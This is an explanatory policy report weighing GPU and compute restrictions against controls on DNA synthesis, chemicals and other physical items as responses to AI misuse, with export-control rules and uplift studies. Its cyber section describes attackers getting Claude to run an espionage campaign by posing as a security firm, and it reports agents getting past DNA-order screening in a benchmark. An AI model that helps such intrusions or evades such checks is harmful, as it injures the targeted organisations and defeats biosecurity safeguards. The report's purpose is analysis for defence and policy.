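# GPU restrictions, linear algebra software and controls on physical dual-use items as responses to AI misuse

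## What is being compared, and what makes a restriction proportionate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots run on large numbers of specialised computer chips. Misuse means deliberately using such a system to cause harm, for example to design a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Some proposals would make misuse harder by restricting the chips, or even the mathematical software that runs on them. Critics point out that almost all uses of these tools are harmless, and would prefer states to control the physical items an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA, toxic chemicals and explosives. Supporters reply that large amounts of computing power ("compute") are among the few ingredients of AI that a government can count, locate and withhold.

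One example of a chip restriction is the ownership limit proposed on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The limit would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres. Nine of them would cost at least 270,000 dollars. The proposal appears under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*.

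A control on physical items could require companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders and customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how a supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter published by GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The United States has since adopted a partial requirement, which binds only buyers who take federal research money, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains.

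### What a GPU does

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Firms first built GPUs to draw video game graphics. People now often use the term loosely for any chip built for AI, as this report does.

The calculation that matters most is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, take a row of the left grid and a column of the right grid, multiply the numbers pair by pair, and add up the results:

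$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\5&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}13&2\\19&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The 13 at the top left is 2×4 + 1×5, and the 2 beside it is 2×0 + 1×2. In the bottom row, 19 is 1×4 + 3×5 and 6 is 1×0 + 3×2. The whole calculation takes eight multiplications and four additions, or twelve floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit in which AI researchers count computation. The four sums don't depend on one another, so a chip with four arithmetic units can do them all at once. Multiplying two grids with 4,096 rows and columns each takes about 137 billion FLOP, and the nearly 17 million entries of the answer are still independent of one another, which makes this the sort of job a GPU does well.

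The left grid can represent one layer of a neural network. Each of its rows holds the weights of one artificial neuron, each column of the right grid holds one input, such as a fragment of text turned into numbers, and the product gives every neuron's response to every input. A large language model consists of many such layers with some lighter arithmetic in between.

But the left grid could also be an instruction to stretch a shape in a video game. The columns on the right would then be two corners of the shape, at (4, 5) and (0, 2), and the same product would move them to (13, 19) and (2, 6). Weather services use large matrices to combine new observations with the previous forecast. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray light passes through the body from many angles, and software can reconstruct an image of the tissue inside by solving a huge set of linear equations. All these jobs use the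 same kind of arithmetic, and no one could tell from a single product which job it belonged to.

Lawyers call an item dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. GPUs are dual-use, and so is synthetic DNA, which researchers order mostly for harmless work. A DNA supplier can learn more from an order than a GPU seller can, because the order includes the sequence, which the supplier can check against a list of dangerous sequences before shipping. GPU buyers give a quantity and an address, and decide what to compute after the sale. A GPU seller who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to go by who the customer is or how many chips they want.

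AI chips differ from the chips in home computers more in degree than in kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, puts the capacity of an H100 AI chip at 3 to 10 times that of most consumer PC hardware in the *Summary* of its draft treaty. The price gap is wider. Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends chip regulation in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, puts the price of an H100 at 40,000 dollars and infers that no household device costing less contains one.

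### Training, inference and two kinds of harm

Training produces an AI model from data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, sets out how differently they consume compute: a training run takes an enormous amount in one concentrated stretch, usually on a supercomputer, while a single request to the finished model takes very little. (Add up the requests of hundreds of millions of users and inference can overtake training by several orders of magnitude.)

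The distinction between training and inference matters a good deal for misuse, because a person planning an attack will usually need only inference. They need one finished model and enough hardware to run it, or an account with a company that runs it for them. A limit on training stops new models from being created but does nothing about existing ones. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this about their own draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states that its framework focuses on preventing training and that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".

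Scher and colleagues propose a halt mainly because of misalignment and AI takeover. They fear a system that pursues goals nobody meant it to have and becomes capable enough to disempower humanity, which could happen without any user intending harm. They list reduced misuse, unemployment and geopolitical instability as further benefits. Alexander's essay defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would each know where all the AI chips are. Its stated targets are AI takeover and the concentration of power in a few hands.

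A conclusion about misuse therefore doesn't settle whether these proposals are wise. For someone who accepts the takeover argument, any reduction in misuse from the chip limit is an added benefit, but someone who rejects it has to justify all the burdens of the limit by misuse alone, which is much harder.

One popular argument for strict limits is also weaker for misuse than for takeover. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prefers a limit that is too low because it hampers a few people's interesting projects, whereas one that is too high "means everyone dies". With stakes like that, nobody needs to work out the right number of chips carefully. But Scher and colleagues themselves think humanity can probably survive the catastrophes that malicious users might cause. If they are right, one could at least try to estimate the harm from setting a misuse limit too low or too high, and the chosen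 level needs an argument.

### Hardware measures from mild to severe

"Restricting GPUs" can refer to many different measures. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, sort them by whether a government wants to see who is using large amounts of compute (visibility), steer compute towards some projects and away from others (allocation), or stop people from breaking rules (enforcement). This suggests a rough order of severity, starting with measures that only give visibility, since those leave people free to do what they did before.

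1. Reporting. Owners of large clusters, or developers who start large training runs, tell the government about them.
2. Customer checks. Chip sellers and cloud companies establish who is buying large amounts of compute, much as banks identify their account holders.
3. Export licences. A seller needs permission before shipping certain chips to certain countries or firms.
4. Limits on training runs. Owning the chips stays legal, but a developer may not train a model with more than a set number of FLOP, or needs approval first.
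5. Limits on possession. Nobody may keep more than a set number of chips outside monitored sites.

The order describes what a measure does to someone who falls under it, not how many people it covers. An export licensing rule is a mild nuisance to an exporter who gets a licence, but it completely shuts out a foreign laboratory whose supplier does not get one. A possession limit of 16 H100s, the line in MIRI's draft, would catch very few individuals, even though it sounds draconian. Notes on the draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article V Chip Consolidation* put the price of 16 H100s at around 500,000 dollars in mid-2025. Owners of small clusters above the line might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. If the line were a single chip, the same type of rule would reach university departments and small firms.

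Severe measures also tend to require milder ones. A government can't enforce a cap on possession without knowing who buys chips, so under MIRI's draft states would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. The notes mention a stricter variant that would register every such chip and sale. The cap therefore reduces privacy even for buyers whose holdings are far below it.

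Informed people disagree about how burdensome even the measures in the milder half of the list would be. Alexander compares Plan A's factory inspections and customer registration with the American rules for medicines such as Xanax. He guesses that these measures would move chip-making from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of industries, ranked by how annoying their regulation is. He based this guess on his own estimate of a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile and an estimate from a chip expert he consulted of a move from the 20th to the 95th, both given in a footnote.

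Heim and colleagues generally favour governing compute, but would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing. They call compute controls a blunt tool, especially when used for allocation and enforcement, because they act far upstream of both the harm and the benefit. They think ordinary penalties after the fact are better suited to much inappropriate use of AI, except where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate for.

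### The proportionality test

Courts have had to deal with blunt tools for a long time, and the method many of them use is to put four questions to a restriction:

- Is its aim legitimate?
- Does it actually serve that aim?
- Would a milder measure serve the aim as well?
- Does the gain justify the burden?

The Supreme Court of Canada set out its test for proportionality in *R v Oakes* (1986). Canadian law at the time treated anyone caught with an illegal drug as intending to sell it, unless the accused could prove otherwise. The court accepted that fighting the drug trade was an important aim but struck down the presumption, because possession of a small quantity does not support an inference of trafficking. The parallel with chips is loose, since a cap on GPUs involves no presumption of guilt, but the case shows that a rule against possession is open to challenge when possession is a poor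 guide to harm.

The Court of Justice of the European Union asks much the same questions but can be far more lenient in answering them. In the 1990 *Fedesa* case, it upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, holding that where lawmakers have wide discretion, a court should overturn a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. The outcome of the test therefore depends a lot on who has to prove what and how much courts defer to the legislature.

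The nearest American counterpart is narrow tailoring. When a law burdens a fundamental right, US courts commonly ask whether it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more than it must. This test covers roughly the first three questions but has no separate step for weighing gain against burden. Montana has applied it to computers by statute. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires state restrictions on privately owned computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) counts an interest as compelling only if it "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means".

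Much of the argument between chip restrictions and physical controls concerns the third question, and depends mostly on whether the milder measure would work as well. DNA screening is plainly milder than a cap on GPUs, but it is an alternative only for attacks that need synthetic DNA. It would not stop someone who uses AI to break into a bank's network, because that person has no need to order DNA. The question therefore has to be asked separately for each kind of misuse, and the answers may differ.

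### A worked example with invented figures

The fourth question calls for some arithmetic. Every figure in this example is invented, and none is an estimate of a real measure.

Suppose an attack would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so the expected loss is $100 billion a year. Measure A, a broad restriction on hardware, cuts that chance by a fifth and costs $50 billion a year. Measure B, a narrow check on a physical item, cuts it by two fifths and costs $100 million a year.

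| Invented case | Yearly saving (billion dollars) | Yearly cost (billion dollars) | Net (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| B alone | 40 | 0.1 | +39.9 |
| A added once B is in place | 12 | 50 | −38 |
| B added once A is in place | 32 | 0.1 | +31.9 |

A saves less after B because B has already cut the expected loss to 60 billion, and a fifth of that is 12 billion. At a cost of 50 billion, A costs more than it saves either way. If it cost 15 billion, a government that considered A first would adopt it because it saves 20 billion, while one that had started with B would reject it because it now saves only 12 billion. Both calculations would be correct. Because the order can change the decision, there is a reason to try the cheap, narrow measure first and then ask what the broad one still adds.

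The result is sensitive to the inputs, which nobody knows well. If A again costs 50 billion, it would break even on its own at a yearly attack chance of 2.5% instead of 1%, and on top of B at about 4.2%. Experts could easily disagree by more than that about an attack that has never happened. If the damage were ten times larger, A would pass comfortably whether it was assessed before or after B.

The figure of 12 also depends on the unstated assumption that A stops the same share of the attacks B misses as of attacks in general. A would add nothing if it stopped only attacks that B would also stop, and it would keep its full 20 billion if it stopped only attacks that B misses. AI takeover is close to the second case, at least where B is a check on DNA orders, because a takeover need not involve a DNA order. Someone who wants A mainly because of the takeover risk therefore has little reason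 to value it less once B is in place.

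## Where does AI help someone who wants to cause harm, and what else do they need?

A check on a physical item can only stop attacks that need the item. To see which ones do, it helps to split a harmful project into five steps:

- Intention: somebody has to want the harm.
- Knowledge: they have to learn how to cause it.
- Materials: they have to obtain whatever physical things the plan calls for.
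- Skilled work: they have to carry the plan out, at a laboratory bench or at a keyboard.
- Delivery: the result has to reach the victims.

Most people don't want to cause harm. "They're busy," says David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The few who do want to kill on a large scale rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will supply what they lack, because a malicious but otherwise average person could rent an expert's intelligence.

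Whether he is right depends on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with their other resources. A would-be attacker already has search engines, textbooks and instructional videos, so a chatbot that repeats what those contain provides little uplift, unless the obstacle was finding and combining the information. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, thinks it often was. He told Transformer that getting a full answer to a typed question is starkly different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing.

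For a person who has decided to try, the remaining four steps multiply. Write *k*, *m*, *s* and *d* for the chances of getting through knowledge, materials, skilled work and delivery, each given success at the steps before it. The chance of completing the project is then

$$P = k \times m \times s \times d$$

In an invented example, someone has a 20% chance of learning how to cause harm, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 50% chance of delivering the result. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% chance of success. If AI raises the chance of learning how to 80%, the total rises to 1%. If suppliers then start checking their customers and the chance of getting the materials falls from 50% to 5%, the total drops to 0.1%, which is lower than it was before AI. For a cyber attack, however, the chance of getting the materials is already close to 100%,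 and there is hardly anything for suppliers to withhold.

The formula also limits how much AI can add by helping with any one step. If someone already had an 80% chance of learning how, a perfect tutor can multiply their overall chance of success by at most 1.25, unless it also helps with the lab work.

### Biology: strong test scores, weak results at the bench

The best-known measure of AI's knowledge of practical biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about identifying and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that newer models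 score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a new model's test results, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

AI agents, models that can run programs and take a series of actions on their own, also do well at biology tasks done on a computer. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks: designing DNA fragments, writing code for laboratory robots, and getting past the checks on DNA orders. The last result means that improvements in AI could weaken a control on materials. The agents did less well where a task required new reasoning as well as published knowledge.

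An attack would involve a person using the model, though, and people may use it badly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices up to 13 hours for difficult problems. Some novices had language models and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

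The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. *Novice Uplift?*, an essay critical of the study, gives the accuracies behind the multiplier as 5% without AI and 17% with it (a raw ratio closer to 3.4), so even the novices with AI got most answers wrong. The study also involved no laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks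 that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's primary outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI may still have helped, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

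The finer measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a fourfold gain like the one on computer tasks look unlikely, at least for these models.

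Models that outscored virologists may have helped novices so little because the work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for it that people acquire by watching and doing. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a think tank, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

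Better chatbots will change little if novices fail mainly because text can't teach hands-on skills. But if novices fail because of chatbot errors, such as naming the wrong reagent, the obstacle shrinks as accuracy improves, and the rise in virology scores since 2025 suggests that it has been shrinking.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Most earlier experiments tested written work, and the few that tested hands-on laboratory work were small or brief, as Hong and colleagues note. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites two of the written experiments, an OpenAI study of 100 people and a RAND exercise on attack plans. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the AI available at the time.

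The trial may understate what a novice could do now, because newer models are available and the participants had little practice with AI. They had four hours of training in how to use it, and many never showed the models a photograph of their work. In other respects the trial was easier than reality. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. About 94% of the participants still failed, even though they did not have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, as a real attacker would.

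AI developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had run small in-house trials in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and these contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. By September 2026 all three companies were vetting users who wanted access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These precautions do not show that the danger exists, although the companies know more than outsiders about their own models.

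Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024 that governments should control almost every part of the biological weapons production chain other than the AI, because making such a weapon takes specialised equipment, know-how and a lot of experimenting. His view that language models add little to what people can find on the internet has held up poorly for work done on a computer, but his point about equipment has held up better because a chatbot can't supply a laboratory or the materials in it.

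A novice's lack of laboratory skill will protect the public less if machines take over more of the bench work. Some laboratories already let customers run experiments remotely by sending code to robots. For *ABC-Bench*, researchers ran scripts written by an OpenAI model on such a robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. But the owner of a remote laboratory can check customers' identities, and Ball's list of controls included this check.

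### Chemical weapons and explosives

In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Several people who work on biological risk mentioned the attack to The Irish Times because they fear that AI could make it easier for similar groups to carry out such attacks.

There is little evidence on how much easier AI makes it to produce chemical weapons. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, covers chemistry as well as biology. But chemistry tests, like virology tests, measure a model's knowledge, not what someone can make with its help. Nobody seems to have run a randomised laboratory trial for chemical weapons like the one Hong and colleagues ran for biology.

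Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in July 2026 that militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI tools, including to design explosive devices. This does not show uplift, because an insurgent group may well know how to build bombs without a chatbot.

The chemical case is in one respect simpler than the biological one, because the harm from a poison or an explosive is limited by how much starting material the attacker can get. A microbe can multiply, so a small sample may be enough to start with. AI may help with the recipe and with fixing mistakes, but somebody still has to obtain the ingredients, and sellers or regulators can watch for suspicious purchases.

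### Cyber attacks: knowledge and skilled work from the same source

The gap between answering questions and doing the work is much narrower in hacking, because the work consists of text and commands. An AI agent can look for a weakness, write the code to exploit it, run the code and try something else if it fails, so the person using it doesn't have to learn to do these things by hand.

AISI measures this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human professional about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged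 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The new Mythos version also finished a second range in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that range before. AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to track how long a task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and both new models then performed well above that trend.

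These were small networks without active defenders, and the models started with access and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but left open whether it could break into well-defended ones. Even this narrower conclusion is worrying, because many real organisations have small, weakly defended systems. The companies have since built stronger models, so the spring results probably understate what the best systems can do now.

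Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a real attack that used AI. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it considers sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers got Claude to help by posing as a security firm testing defences. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts.

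The 80 to 90% figure comes from Anthropic and measures AI's share of the labour, which is different from uplift. A state-sponsored group presumably has its own hackers and could have attacked at least some of these targets without Claude. AI clearly gave the group cheap labour, which allows the same number of people to attack more victims. The case is weak evidence on whether a beginner could have done the same, but it shows that AI can carry out much of a real intrusion without anyone having to buy a restricted substance.

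### Fraud and persuasion

The skilled part of a con artist's work is conversation, and AI has become very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text chat with a persuader. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The advantage over professional canvassers was 5.9 points.

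In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. Fraudsters could benefit because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made things up.

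AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This is more reassuring about propaganda, whose effect usually has to last until people vote, than about scams, where a victim only has to pay once.

Persuading someone to donate £1 is very different from stealing their pension. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, the charity was real, and a typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes, which is more time than a stranger who emails someone may ever get. Hackenburg and colleagues list scams among the possible misuses and note that a shortage of human workers used to limit them, but they did not test any. AISI has built a more relevant method, which measures how much text-based models assist in three complex fraud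 and cybercrime scenarios.

### Misuse without a material input

Put side by side, the four kinds of misuse differ most in the materials column:

| Kind of misuse | Where AI can help | Materials the attacker must obtain | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Knowledge and digital design; at the bench, a modest benefit at most from mid-2025 models | A pathogen or the DNA to make one, reagents, laboratory equipment | Release among people, animals or crops |
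| Chemical and explosive | Knowledge and planning; little measured | Starting chemicals and equipment | Release or detonation near the victims |
| Cyber | Knowledge and most of the skilled work | None beyond an ordinary computer and a connection | Through the victim's own network |
| Fraud and persuasion | The conversation itself, with many people at once | None beyond an ordinary computer or phone | Through messaging services, and for fraud a way to collect the money |

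In the biological and chemical rows, somebody other than the attacker usually handles the materials first and can refuse to hand them over. That makes the materials step a control point, meaning a step that many routes to harm must pass through and where somebody can check or refuse access. An attacker might get around it by taking a pathogen from nature or stealing a chemical from a factory. But the control can work even if nobody knows whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

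Suppliers can't withhold what hackers and scammers need without also cutting off nearly everyone else. Some critics want states to regulate dangerous physical items instead of chips, but this would fully address only part of the problem. If AI misuse turns out to be mainly hacking and scams, even perfect screening of DNA orders would not prevent most of it.

AI-assisted hacking needs one unusual physical input, the chips that run the model, so supporters of chip restrictions have a fair point. On AISI's cyber ranges, results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, which suggests that the amount of computation matters. But attackers don't have to own the chips. The group that Anthropic caught was using Anthropic's service, and one misuser needs far less computation than training a model does.

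### What defenders can do instead

Where nobody can withhold the materials, defenders can make the delivery step harder. In a cyber attack, this step takes place on the victim's own equipment, so the victim has some control over it. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing security updates promptly, restricting who can access what, configuring systems properly and keeping thorough logs. These measures work against any attacker, with or without AI, and don't restrict anyone's access to computing.

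Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it corrects, and every organisation that hasn't installed the fix is exposed. If AI helps attackers do this faster, an update schedule that was adequate when the work took a skilled person several weeks may be too slow.

Defenders can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. In July 2026, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. It would help if developers gave security teams and the makers of important software access to strong new models before the public, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as capable. The head start is short, however. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that models anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models did four to seven months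 earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Defending against AI-assisted attacks may also be expensive. Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes, interpreted the Mythos results as turning security into a spending contest, in which defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. He may be too pessimistic, because a software maker that fixes a flaw protects all its customers at once, while each attacker has to pay for their own search. But a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff could not win such a contest. A hardware restriction that made AI more expensive for everyone would raise the hospital's costs as well as the attacker's.

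Defences against fraud look weaker if they rely on the victims. People in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. The accounts scammers use to reach people and the payments victims send them are better places to intervene. Phone companies, messaging services and banks can verify who opens an account, and a bank can delay a large transfer to a new recipient. These control points are weaker than the supply of a rare chemical, because billions of honest messages and payments pass through the same channels and overly strict checks would obstruct them.

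How well network defence can replace a control on materials depends on what the attacker wants. If they want to attack one particular bank, and that bank patches quickly and monitors its network, its defences may stop them as surely as a supplier's refusal would. An attacker who wants to extort money from any organisation can look for one with outdated defences. Controls on DNA suppliers have a similar weakness, because a buyer refused by one company can try another. But a government can realistically inspect every company that makes DNA to order, while it can't check every network in the country.

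## Which GPUs are restricted today, and against whom?

A chip company can refuse a buyer, as a DNA supplier can, and US law requires it to refuse some. Since October 2022, US companies have typically needed an export licence to sell advanced chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence.

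BIS was worried about the Chinese state. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the controls a year after they began, gives their purpose as limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance technology. BIS believed that China wanted AI models trained on these chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Weapons of mass destruction also come up in debates about AI misuse, but BIS was concerned about a government with an army and its own laboratories rather than a novice using a chatbot.

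The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because China was getting chips through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS planned to approve most applications for countries not under a US arms embargo and to refuse those for Macau and the embargoed countries, of which there are now 22, including China, Russia and Iran. Companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country (together, the "listed countries") faced the same restrictions wherever in the world they wanted the chips.

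### How the rules measure a chip

Every item on the US control list has a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Some equipment containing these chips already had a different number, and BIS adds the suffix ".z" to that number so that the chip restrictions also apply to the equipment.

A chip's classification depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates from the maker's own performance claims. The basic unit is a multiply-accumulate, meaning one multiplication and the addition that follows it, as in the matrix products described earlier. BIS counts this as two operations:

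$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length}$$

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, or 1,979 trillion operations, so its TPP is

$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same result. A chip therefore does not score higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but BIS uses the speed for ordinary matrices.

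TPP alone would leave a gap, because a buyer could link many small chips that each fall below the limit. BIS therefore also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 19.4. Since October 2023, the limits have been as follows:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
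| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's performance is more than three times the main limit. BIS adopted the density measure because its 2022 test had been easy to avoid. That test restricted only fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing speed but a slower connection, and sold it legally in China until BIS changed the test.

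Most consumer graphics cards are exempt. 3A090 applies to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about 1,600 dollars when it came out in 2022, exceeds that threshold with a TPP of roughly 5,285. The 2023 revision therefore stopped Nvidia from selling it freely in China, though people in the United States can still buy it without restriction. Nvidia then made a slightly slower model for Chinese customers, the RTX 4090 D.

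### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and divided countries into three groups, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Eighteen allies would have kept almost unrestricted access, while China and other embargoed countries would have got no chips. Most of the world would have been in the middle group, where each country could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Companies in those countries could have applied for more if they met strict security requirements.

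Small orders in the middle group needed no licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. A senior official told reporters that orders like those universities and research organisations place would qualify, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

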